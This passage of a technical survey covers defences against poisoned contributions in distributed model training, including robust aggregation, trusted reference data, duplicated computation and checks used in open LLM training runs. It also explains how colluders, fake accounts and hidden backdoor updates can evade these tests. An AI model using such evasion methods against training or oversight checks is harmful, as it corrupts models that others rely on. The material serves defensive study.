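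Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a formal version of this argument in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They constructed two training problems in which the server receives identical information. In one, a fraction δ of the contributors are honest but have unusual data, and in the other those contributors are attackers who behave the same way. Whatever the server does, the squared length of the honest average gradient at the final model will be at least δζ²/4 in one of the two problems, where ζ² is the limit on the variance among honest gradients. For the nine numbers, δ is 2/9 and the variance is 11.1, so taking the square root gives an error of at least 0.79, slightly below the exact figure of 0.89.

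Longer training and a cleverer formula don't help, because the server lacks the information to tell the two cases apart. Detectors have the same limit. A three-sigma test would have to treat the two groups of ten the same way in both cases, so it would either keep an attack or throw out the only data on a rare disease.

Some rules come within a constant factor of this limit. Allouah and colleagues do this by replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates (itself included) before applying one of the older rules. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this even when contributors compress their updates, as in Covenant-72B.

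Karimireddy and colleagues also identify an exception, which arises when the model is large enough to fit every honest contributor's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so honest contributors agree more closely and an attack becomes easier to spot. They consider this typical of realistic settings, but their proof also requires the differences between honest gradients to shrink in step with the average gradient, at a rate that depends on the poisoned share.

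The limit assumes attackers who can send any update. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only mislabel their training data and must otherwise follow the training procedure. When honest contributors' data differ enough from one another, the plain mean is within a constant factor of the best achievable error, and robust aggregation rules do not always beat it.

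### How the rules have fared

Krum dates from 2017, the median and trimmed mean for this purpose from 2018, and clipping from 2021. Researchers designed the first three for contributors with similar data, and they can do harm when the data differ, even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest contributors whose data differed from one another and contained far more of some digits than others. The plain mean and clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median had largely ignored the less common digits.

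They then had 5 of 25 contributors copy one honest contributor exactly. The copies look honest because they match honest updates, but they make that contributor's data seem more typical than they are. Accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, compared with 93% for the plain mean and 92% for clipping. Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in random pairs before applying a rule. It raised accuracy to 53% with Krum and 79% with the median. But one poisoned update contaminates its whole pair, which in the worst case halves the share of attackers a rule can tolerate.

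The averaging step that Allouah and colleagues propose helps more. With 4 of 17 contributors poisoned and very heterogeneous data, adding this step raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70% for Krum, from 19% to 75% for the median and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. The plain mean reached 98% without attackers.

Clipping reduces the pull of distant updates but doesn't remove it. If the server repeats the clipping step on the nine numbers until the result stops changing, it settles at 2.29, still above the honest mean. To fix this, Wang and colleagues ignore any update further than τ from the current estimate, and their rule settles at exactly 2.0 on the same numbers. In tests with 6 of 20 contributors poisoned and fairly heterogeneous data, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 92%. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and an equivalent of clipping all fell to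 about 10% under at least one attack, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of attacks, since Wang and colleagues enlarged one so that it would exceed honest updates in size. Against attacks that stayed small, clipping usually did a little better than their rule.

The choice of τ brings the method close to a three-sigma test. When the estimate sits at the honest mean, τ is √((1 − δ)/δ) times the honest standard deviation, which is exactly three standard deviations with 10% poisoned and two with 20%. The method estimates the standard deviation from the MAD. The main difference from the detectors is that an update more than τ from the estimate loses its influence for one step of one round, and its sender faces no other penalty.

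In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) go further by learning how much each contributor should count. Their method, FedLAW, minimises Σwᵢfᵢ(θ), where θ is the model, fᵢ is its error on contributor i's data and wᵢ is that contributor's weight. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number may be above zero. In each round, the server sends out a trial model and the contributors report their errors and gradients on it. The server then raises the weights of contributors whose updates agree with the weighted average of the new gradients and lowers the weights of those reporting large errors. This requires the server and contributors to exchange messages twice per round instead of once.

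In tests with 200 contributors, 40% of them poisoned, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset when attackers used false labels, compared with 62.2% for the best older rule, a combination of Krum and trimming. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data varied more between contributors, FedLAW led by about three percentage points. Against small, carefully hidden changes, it only matched the strongest older rules.

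FedLAW limits influence in a way that can also point to culprits. Its weights usually settle within 20 rounds, with attackers at or near zero, so anyone who can read the weights has a list of suspects. If the trainer allows only 120 of 200 weights to be above zero, FedLAW excludes at least 80 contributors even when everyone is honest.

Nearly all these figures come from researchers testing their own methods on data they had divided artificially. Malkani's hospital study is a useful check because it proposes no new rule and uses data with real divisions. With one hospital attacking, robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5 points on the skin images, while the plain mean lost 9.4. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, they gave almost no benefit, as the unweighted rules finished within a point of the plain mean. Krum could not run there because it needs five contributors to tolerate one attacker.

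The rules also reduced accuracy when every hospital was honest. On the skin images, it fell from 49.6% with the plain mean to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum, while clipping lost only 0.2 points. The median, trimmed mean and clipping reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart data and the largest in the skin images, where the median cut that hospital's influence to about half of an equal share. A hospital may never find out that it lost half its influence to a median, whereas a detector's false alarm leaves a record that the hospital can dispute.

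### The attacker who is never named

One objection to limiting influence alone is that an unidentified attacker can try again in every round. The total damage can keep growing even if the damage in each round is limited, and Wang and colleagues note that the bias left by clipping compounds over rounds. Small coordinated deviations can exploit this, as a later section explains. An unidentified attacker also keeps any other benefits of taking part. The blockchain marketplace described earlier, for example, would keep paying the attacker if it relied only on a median.

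Supporters of robust aggregation can reply that expulsion makes mistakes permanent. Even at the ideal false-alarm rate of one in 370, an honest contributor has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds, if the rounds are independent. At 1.65%, SURA's rate in its main test, the chance is 81%. A network that expelled contributors at the first alarm, as Sen's does, would then lose most of its honest members. In practice, the false alarms would repeatedly hit contributors with unusual data, who are the hardest to replace.

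Malkani's experiments measured how much such a loss can reduce accuracy. He trained each model with every hospital honest, with one hospital attacking, and with that hospital absent. When either of the two largest heart hospitals was absent, accuracy under the median, clipping and a related rule fell by 15.0 to 19.1 points. When the same hospital stayed and sent poisoned updates, accuracy fell by at most another 2.6 points. Most of the apparent attack damage therefore came from losing honest data, and wrongly expelling the hospital would cause the same loss. The hospital's own patients would suffer too, since staying out of the shared model lowered one heart hospital's accuracy on its own cases by up to 34.4 points.

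This reply is strongest for small groups in which each member holds data that nobody else has. The loss was much smaller for less dominant members. With two of the smaller skin-image centres absent, accuracy under the same rules fell by 1.5 points or less. The reply is even weaker against detectors such as CustodianFL, which exclude a suspect's model for one round and let the contributor return in the next. In a project like Covenant-72B, where the organisers hand out the text, another contributor can take over an expelled contributor's share, so a wrongful expulsion does the model little harm. But since anyone can join such a project, an expelled attacker can also sign up again under another name.

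## The case for checking contributors against a trusted reference

An attacker who can sign up under many names gets second chances, and each new account also adds a value to the mean, the median and the vote. With enough accounts, the attacker becomes the majority against which everyone else is measured. Detectors and robust aggregation share this weakness because both judge contributors against one another. A third group of researchers would instead compare submissions with a trusted reference, meaning data, answers or computations that the trainer knows to be right without relying on the contributors under test.

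Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, attribute the failures of peer comparison to the lack of a "root of trust". Any contributor could be malicious, so the server cannot safely use any one update to judge the others. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses hardware as the reference. A secure enclave in each contributor's processor records the training and signs a report, which the server verifies before accepting the update.

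A reference can also settle cases that comparing contributors with each other cannot. In the earlier example of nine numbers, the server could not determine whether the two contributors who sent 10 were attackers or hospitals with a rare disease. A trainer who has a few verified records of that disease can test whether the two updates improve the model's predictions on those records.

### Control questions for labellers

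For labellers, the usual reference is a set of control questions (also called gold questions) whose answers the trainer knows. The trainer mixes them into the ordinary work and counts how many each labeller gets right.

These questions suit the three-sigma test well because the trainer can calculate σ from a formula. If honest labellers answer a share p of n questions correctly, their scores have a mean of np and a standard deviation (σ) of √(np(1 − p)). With 30 questions and honest labellers who are right 95% of the time, the mean is 28.5 and the standard deviation is 1.19. The cut-off is 28.5 − 3 × 1.19 = 24.9, so the trainer flags anyone with 24 or fewer correct answers. A labeller who is right 70% of the time has a 92% chance of being caught, while honest labellers fail about once in 300 tests. Poisoned labellers cannot inflate this σ, and the test works even if they are in the majority.

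The false-alarm rate depends on honest labellers being equally good. An honest labeller who is right 90% of the time would fail the test about 7% of the time. The trainer should therefore set p by testing trusted people of ordinary skill rather than the best experts available.

A labeller who lies about only one subject is much harder to catch. Suppose the subject comes up in one question in 50, and the labeller always answers those questions falsely and the rest honestly. Their overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.1%, and they fail the test about 1.5% of the time. More than half of such labellers will see no control question on the subject. Adding control questions about it would expose them quickly, but the trainer would have to guess which subject the attacker has chosen.

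Labellers may also learn to recognise the control questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag control questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) gives a similar warning about attackers with many accounts. If a platform draws each labeller's 30 control questions from a pool of 100, an attacker with 20 accounts will see 99% of the pool at least twice. Ordinary questions repeat far less often, so the attacker can answer the repeated ones correctly and lie on the rest.

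Preference labelling makes the problem worse because many pairs of answers have no agreed winner. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes testing labellers only on pairs where the right choice is highly certain. That makes the scoring fair, but a labeller who is honest about obvious pairs and dishonest about close ones would pass.

The best way to stop labellers from recognising the checked items and treating them differently is to choose those items after all the labels are in. The trainer picks some at random and judges them personally. But the trainer's work then grows with the number of labellers. To limit that work, *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes a hierarchy in which a supervisor checks a few workers at the top and the workers in each layer check those below.

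### A small clean dataset

For model updates, the trainer can hold a small set of clean examples. Cao and colleagues call this the root dataset and use as few as 100 examples. In each round of their method, FLTrust, the server trains the current model on the root dataset to produce an update of its own, g₀. It then processes each contributor's update gᵢ in three steps:

1. It gives the update a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with g₀, or zero if the similarity is negative.
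2. It rescales the update to the same length as g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Suppose four updates have similarities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7. FLTrust scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which gives them weights of 53%, 40%, 7% and 0%. If the third contributor is an attacker, sending an update 100 times as long won't increase its influence, because the server shrinks the update to the standard length. Like robust aggregation, FLTrust limits influence without expelling anyone, but its limits depend on the server's own update rather than on the group.

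Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of contributors poisoned in the main experiments. On MNIST digits divided unevenly among contributors, an attack designed against the median and trimmed mean raised the median's error rate from 6% to 43%. FLTrust's error rate under the same attack was 6%, close to the 4% that plain averaging had with no attack. On that dataset, FLTrust also withstood the existing attacks with up to 90% of contributors poisoned, far above the one-half limit for peer comparison. FLTrust also withstood an attack that Cao and colleagues designed specifically against it, with between 40% and 60% of contributors poisoned, depending on the dataset.

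A trainer with a small set of clean data can still benefit from contributors. A model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without attacks. A hundred examples can indicate roughly the right direction for a model update, even though they are too few to train a good model.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final model can be from the ideal one, however many contributors are poisoned. The proof assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that the honest contributors' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. The limit grows roughly with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, it is too loose to be useful in practice, so the case for FLTrust rests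 on the experiments.

Those experiments also show how much damage a biased reference can do. Cao and colleagues gradually increased the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. The table gives the highest error rate in any of their tests, with and without attacks.

| Share of root examples from one class | MNIST digits (uneven data) | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
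|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias did little harm, but severe bias left the model no better than guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, this happened at 80% bias even without an attack. An honest contributor whose data have no counterpart in the root dataset may also lose its weight, because its update may point away from the server's. The hospital with the rare disease would then fare no better than under a median.

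A single reference therefore works poorly when contributors' data differ widely. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) divides contributors into groups with similar data and gives each group its own trusted reference. On CIFAR-10, this improved on FLTrust by more than 50% under two of the attacks that Cao and colleagues used. However, somebody must collect clean data for every group.

The cost of a trusted reference depends on who runs the training. Cao and colleagues mention that Google asked employees to type on its phone keyboard to create clean data for a next-word predictor. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a cheaper case, in which the provider had already trained the first version of an image model on clean data and could keep 1,000 of those images as a reference. In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an outside organisation holds the clean data and audits the updates, so the server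 avoids the expense but has to trust the auditor.

With a reliable reference, very few contributors need to be honest. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) group contributors by how well their models perform on the server's trusted data. Their method needs only an honest server and one honest contributor, and the server does not have to know how many contributors are malicious.

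### Repeating the same computation

A trainer who controls the data can check contributors by giving several of them the same examples and the same starting model. Honest contributors then return identical updates, so any difference is evidence of a fault. The trainer doesn't need to estimate σ or assume that honest updates are Gaussian.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to recover exactly the model that training without attackers would have produced. In the simpler of its two schemes, the coordinator divides contributors into groups, gives everyone in a group the same work and accepts the most common answer. Each group needs 2s + 1 members to withstand s poisoned contributors, so that honest members outnumber attackers even if all the attackers are in one group.

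Guaranteeing exact recovery requires three copies of each computation if one contributor is poisoned, and eleven if five are. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee it with fewer. If 20 out of 100 contributors may be poisoned, each computation needs 41 copies, so all 100 together do about as much useful work as two or three contributors could without duplication.

*Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) reduces the number of copies by making the groups overlap. With seven workers and three copies of each task, the coordinator splits the examples into 35 files, one for each possible trio of workers. Each worker processes 15 files, and any two workers share five. The coordinator links two workers if they agree on all five, then looks for the largest set of workers who are all linked to each other. Honest workers always agree, so if they are in the majority and the attackers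 act independently, the largest set consists of the honest workers and the coordinator can identify the rest as attackers.

Collusion can defeat this check. Suppose three of the seven workers are poisoned. They agree with one honest worker on every file they share with it, and give matching false answers on some files not assigned to that worker. The coordinator finds two sets of four workers who agree with each other, one made up of the honest workers and the other of the attackers plus that honest worker, and cannot tell which set to believe. Aspis falls back on a vote within each trio, followed by a median across the files. The attackers win the vote on ten of the 35 files. DRACO would prevent this, but each worker would have to process all 35 files instead of 15.

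Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that their method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 30% higher on average than that of competing methods under the most sophisticated attacks. The method does not apply to federated learning, where contributors cannot repeat one another's work.

Exact matching also requires identical arithmetic. Computers round off long decimals, so the order of an addition can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics cards add numbers in different orders, so honest contributors with different hardware would fail to match. *Verde* (Arun, 2025) fixes the order of operations so that all hardware produces the same digits. When two providers still disagree, an arbitration procedure determines which is right, so the client needs only one honest provider rather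 than a majority.

### Checks in open training runs

The organisers of open training runs have little computing power to spare for dozens of copies, so they look for cheaper checks. Templar AI, which ran one such project, measures whether each update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its system, Gauntlet. Its validator scores an update Δ as

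L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model, L is its error on a random batch of text D, and β is a small scaling factor. A positive score means that applying a little of the update reduces the error. The scores varied too much between rounds for direct comparison, so the validator ranks contributors within a round and turns the rankings into a long-term rating, as chess federations do with players.

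Contributors can see one another's uploads, so a lazy one could copy a good update. The validator therefore assigns each contributor different text and checks whether the update reduces the error more on that text than on other text. A copied update shows no consistent advantage on the copier's assigned text, so the copier's rating falls. Payments rise with the square of a contributor's score, which makes one strong account more profitable than several weak ones. This discourages people from registering several accounts to earn more, but it doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to pay for influence.

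Templar used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who joined. The validators could compare only five contributors per round, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 with the highest scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a contributor can send one very harmful update before its rating drops. To limit the harm from such an update, they rescale all updates to the same length, so they too combine checking with a limit on influence. The risk of missing malicious behaviour is serious for backdoors, because a contributor who trained on the assigned text plus a few examples containing a trigger could reduce the error on ordinary text about as much as an honest contributor.

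Gauntlet later selected the updates for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and that LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Open participation evidently did not ruin Covenant-72B, but we can't tell from a benchmark score how many contributors tried to poison it or whether a backdoor survived.

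*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, another developer, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and programming problems. Outside contributors ran the current model to generate solutions, and Prime Intellect used them to calculate the updates on its own computers. A dishonest contributor might save money by running a smaller model, or submit text that the model did not generate.

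To catch this, each contributor sends a compact record of the model's internal values along with the text. A trusted validator runs the text through the correct model to recalculate the values, then compares them with the record. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because the validator can process all the words at once. The validator also checks only a random sample of submissions, and contributors don't know which it will choose. Other checks confirm that the contributor worked on the assigned problems and did not cut solutions short. If a submission fails, the contributor pays a financial penalty and loses its place in the project.

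Jaghouar and colleagues report that creating the records slowed generation by about 1% and that verification typically took less than a minute. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The method tolerates small differences between graphics cards that would make exact matching fail.

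Random checks work best against contributors who cheat often. A validator that checked 10% of files would have a 96% chance of catching someone who falsified 30 files, but only a 10% chance of catching someone who falsified one. These checks verify that the right model wrote the text, not that the text is a good example to learn from. For mathematics and code, the trainer can compare solutions with known answers or run tests on them.

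Agora is harder to check because it splits the model between contributors, so nobody submits a complete update. A gatekeeper program verifies each node's software package before the node can join. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes protecting this kind of training further with verifier nodes, which compare the intermediate results passing between contributors with a running average of earlier ones. It reports F1 scores above 90%, where F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. It mainly catches attacks harmful enough to disrupt training.

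### When most contributors are dishonest

A trainer who had to check everything would gain little from using contributors. In two theoretical papers, three researchers calculate how little checking is enough when honest contributors are in the minority.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. There are n raters and n items, and a share α of the raters are reliable. Their ratings roughly follow the manager's own ranking, and their errors are independent. The other raters may collude and may know everything about the method. The manager wants the best share β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the true best on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this is possible with 99% probability if

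- each rater judges on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and
- the manager judges on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither number depends on n, so the manager's work stays the same whether there are a hundred thousand raters or a million.

The method assumes that reliable raters agree with one another. They therefore form a cluster containing at least a share α of all raters, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five. The manager rates a few random items and keeps the cluster whose ratings match best. Two raters rarely judge the same items, so the algorithm first estimates the missing ratings by assuming that the full table of ratings contains only a few distinct patterns.

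The manager's ratings are essential when α is below one half. Attackers could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, for example by rating item 7 as an honest rater would rate item 12. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and nobody could tell which was right without an outside judgment.

The theorem requires much less work from the manager than from each rater. If 40% of raters are reliable, the manager wants the best half of the items and ε is 0.2, the formulas give about 160 items for the manager to rate and 20,000 for each rater, ignoring unspecified constants. Halving ε multiplies the raters' work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues consider the raters' figure higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum.

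*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea from ratings to data in general, including estimating the mean of many updates. It considers what a trainer can learn when only a share α of the data is genuine and the rest may be anything. With no trusted data and α at or below one half, nobody can guarantee a single right answer. Suppose 25 of 100 contributors are honest and send values around 2, while the other 75 form three groups of 25 that imitate the honest spread around 5, 8 and 11. The trainer can't tell from the values which group is honest, so the best possible result is a list of four candidates.

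Attackers can't make the list much longer, because a false answer needs about as many supporters as the true one to look equally credible. They can't easily hide the true answer either, because false values close to the honest ones shift the result only slightly, and those further away form a separate cluster. Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a short list in which at least one answer is approximately right. The list's length depends on α, not on the amount of data. For an average, the error is on the order of σ/√α, where σ is an upper limit on the spread of the genuine data in any direction. With 25% genuine data, that is about two standard deviations.

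A little trusted data is then enough to choose from the list. Separating m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified examples, so going from four candidates to 16 doubles the number required. CustodianFL, for example, inspects a layer of 7,936 parameters. If honest updates to that layer spread equally in every direction, a trainer without the untrusted data would have to average about 2,000 verified ones to reach an error of two standard deviations, compared with a handful to choose among four candidates.

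Choosing the best candidate does not make it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only rough candidates, so even the best one gave a trainer only a rough answer. How best to combine a few trusted examples with a large untrusted set was still unresolved when earlier researchers examined it.

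## How many colluding contributors the test can withstand

A trainer without trusted data can only compare contributors with one another, so the result depends on how many of them collude. If the test computes σ from the whole group, colluders who make up at least a tenth of it can avoid a three-sigma flag by all sending the same extreme value, which inflates σ. Using the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the mean and σ raises the limit to just under one half. A vote among neighbours also fails at one half, but an attacker needs only half of one small panel, which is much easier to control than half of all contributors.

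### Why a tenth is enough

Suppose k of n contributors send the same false value, x, and the rest all send the honest value, 0. Identical honest values give the test its best chance of catching the colluders, because any scatter in the honest values would increase σ.

1. The mean is kx/n, so each false value lies (n − k)x/n above it.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to k(n − k)x²/n. Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, k(n − k)x²/(n(n − 1)).
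3. Dividing the distance in step 1 by the square root of this variance gives each colluder's score in standard deviations, √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)).

The x cancels out, so a value of a million scores no higher than a value of ten. Chamness and Traylor proved this ceiling for k equal outliers in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016). Shiffler had already proved the single-outlier ceiling, (n − 1)/√n, in *Maximum z Scores and Outliers* (1988). If the colluders send different values, the most extreme one can score above the ceiling for k, but the least extreme one cannot, so the test still misses at least one colluder.

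Chamness and Traylor came across the ceiling in data from more than 600,000 disk drives arranged in groups of 14. They scored each disk by how busy it was compared with its group, and no score exceeded 3.474. That limit is 13/√14, which depends only on the group size, although the team that supplied the data attributed it to the physical limits of the disks. The ceiling mattered because each group could tolerate two failed disks but not three. A three-sigma test would miss two equally overworked disks in a group of 14, because neither can score above 2.36.

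The table gives the highest possible score for colluders in groups of different sizes.

| Contributors | One false value | Two matching values | Four matching values | A tenth of the group matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 2.85 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 6.93 | 4.85 | 3.36 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 6.96 | 4.87 | 2.98 |

If a test calculates σ from the group's own values, nothing in a group of ten or fewer can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. For the eight thermometers in the first section, the maximum is 2.47, so such a test would have kept node B even if it had reported 1,000°C. Two colluders who submit matching values escape in a group of 20, and in general, catching k of them takes at least 10k + 1 contributors. Recruiting more contributors doesn't help if the colluders' share stays the same. When they make up one tenth of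 the group, the maximum is 3√((n − 1)/n), which is below three for every n.

This arithmetic largely explains why CustodianFL worked best with a cut-off of half a standard deviation. With four attackers in ten, the ceiling is 1.16 standard deviations, so four of the six cut-offs that Han and colleagues tried (1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3) could not have caught all the attackers, whatever they sent.

Lowering the cut-off lets the test catch larger coalitions but also raises the rate of false alarms. In a large group, a cut-off of t standard deviations can catch colluders who submit matching values as long as their share is below 1/(1 + t²), which is 20% for t = 2 and 50% for t = 1.

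Removing the most extreme value, recalculating σ and testing again can also fail, because masking may prevent the first test from finding anything to remove. In an example from NIST, a test that checks for one outlier at a time finds none and stops, while a test designed for several outliers finds three in the same data.

None of this applies to Sen's original rule, because each node uses its own σ. If two neighbours both sent node A a false reading of 29.5°C, A would find each of them 4.5 standard deviations away, and the second would not hide the first. Sen's rule is instead vulnerable through its majority vote.

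### Repairing the test with the median and MAD

The standard repair is to measure each value's distance from the median in scaled MADs (the median absolute deviation times 1.4826, which matches σ for Gaussian data). *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates this with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, with the fourth misrecorded as 63.1. The mistaken value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, which is Shiffler's ceiling for five values, but it is 1,277.5 scaled MADs from the median.

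The same repair works against colluders. Suppose a server scores ten contributors, and the six honest ones get 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 while four colluders all get 5. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation 2.07, so the colluders are 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, which is the ceiling. The median is 1.075. Half the values lie within 0.15 of it, so the MAD is 0.15 and the scaled MAD 0.222. The colluders are now (5 − 1.075)/0.222, or about 17.6, scaled MADs from the median, and no honest contributor is more than 0.8 away, so any reasonable cut-off separates the two groups.

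Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean and standard deviation, because replacing one value is enough. For the median and MAD, it is about 50%, the highest possible. With purely Gaussian data, however, the median estimates the centre less precisely than the mean, as Rousseeuw and Hubert note.

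The repaired test fails abruptly when half the contributors collude. If five of the ten contributors score 5 and the other five score about 1, the median falls midway between the groups. Everyone is then about 0.7 scaled MADs from the median, so the test flags nobody.

With six colluders at 5 and honest scores of 0.95, 1, 1 and 1.05, the median is 5 and the MAD is zero, because more than half of the values are identical. Any other value is then infinitely many MADs away, and a test that removes outliers on both sides expels the four honest contributors. The colluders can make this look less suspicious by spreading their scores slightly, to 4.9, 4.95, 5, 5, 5.05 and 5.1. The honest four then score between −17.4 and −17.9, close in size to the colluders' score when there were four of them, but with the opposite sign. Statisticians call it swamping when outliers make good data look bad.

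A test that removes only high scores can survive a dishonest majority, provided that the poisoned contributions are the ones that score high. CustodianFL measures each model's distance from the previous round's shared model. With six contributors at a distance of 5, its cut-off of half a standard deviation above the mean would be 4.43, so it would remove all six. But this makes the previous model a kind of trusted reference. The version for attackers who know the defence instead takes its reference from the five submissions closest to their neighbours in the current round. Six colluders with identical models would fill all five places, making the honest models the distant ones.

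The theorems described earlier for an honest minority do not remove the one-half limit either, because they require some trusted data or give several candidate answers instead of one.

### How a neighbourhood falls

Sen's vote fails in the same way when an attacker controls most of a neighbourhood. Suppose node A reads 25.0°C and has seven neighbours, five of them controlled by the attacker. Of those five, B reports 29.5°C and the others report 29.2, 29.4, 29.6 and 29.8. The two honest neighbours, D and E, report 25.2 and 25.9. As before, σ is 1°C.

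1. A finds B's reading 4.5°C away from its own and asks its six other neighbours for theirs.
2. B is more than 3°C from D and E but close to the four other compromised nodes. A therefore clears B and merges its estimate.
3. If B has attached a smaller variance to its estimate than A had, the merging formula keeps B's figure. A now believes that the temperature is 29.5°C.
4. A compares this with D's 25.2°C, finds a gap of 4.3°C and calls another vote. The five compromised nodes all disagree with D by more than 3°C, so A isolates D.
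5. The same happens to E, which is 3.6°C from A's new estimate and at least 3.3°C from every compromised node.

Node A has followed the protocol and expelled both of its honest neighbours. An attacker that could choose which nodes to control would need only five of the 160 in Sen's simulated network, about 3%, to cause this.

### The chance of a bad majority

Suppose attackers cannot choose their positions because a platform draws each panel of labellers at random from a large pool, in which a share p is poisoned. In a panel of three, attackers win the vote if they hold two or three seats, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.2, this is 10.4%.

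| Share of pool poisoned | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

With 20% of the pool poisoned and three labels per pair, attackers would outvote honest labellers on about 1,040 of every 10,000 pairs. Five labels per pair would reduce this to about 580. Adding labels helps much less when 40% of the pool is poisoned. The table assumes that honest labellers agree. If a pair has three labellers and the two honest ones disagree, a single attacker decides the result.

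An attacker can raise the poisoned share by creating fake accounts. On a platform with 1,000 honest labellers, an attacker needs 111 accounts to make up 10% of the pool, 250 for 20% and 667 for 40%. Going from 111 accounts to 250 nearly quadruples the chance of controlling a panel of three.

Attackers can control even more pairs when labellers choose their own tasks. If they do 20% of the work, they fill an average of 0.6 of the three seats on each pair. By taking two seats on some pairs and none on the others, they can control 30% of all pairs, compared with 10.4% under random assignment. Panels of five do not prevent this, because attackers who take three seats at a time can control 33% of the pairs.

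Shared causes of error have a similar effect without any coordination. If a developer uses AI models as labellers, several of them may make the same mistake on the same question. Kohli (2026) measured the effect of this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine leading models from seven model families and 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli marked their answers against the majority answer of 100 people.

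A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, for judgments of which of two AI answers is better.

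The nine judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the vote fell short of the accuracy expected from independent judges by 14 and 7.6 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A tenth labeller who answered those 51 questions correctly would have looked like the outlier. Correlated errors could also help an attacker, because a trick that fools one model may fool most of the panel.

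### Networks without a server

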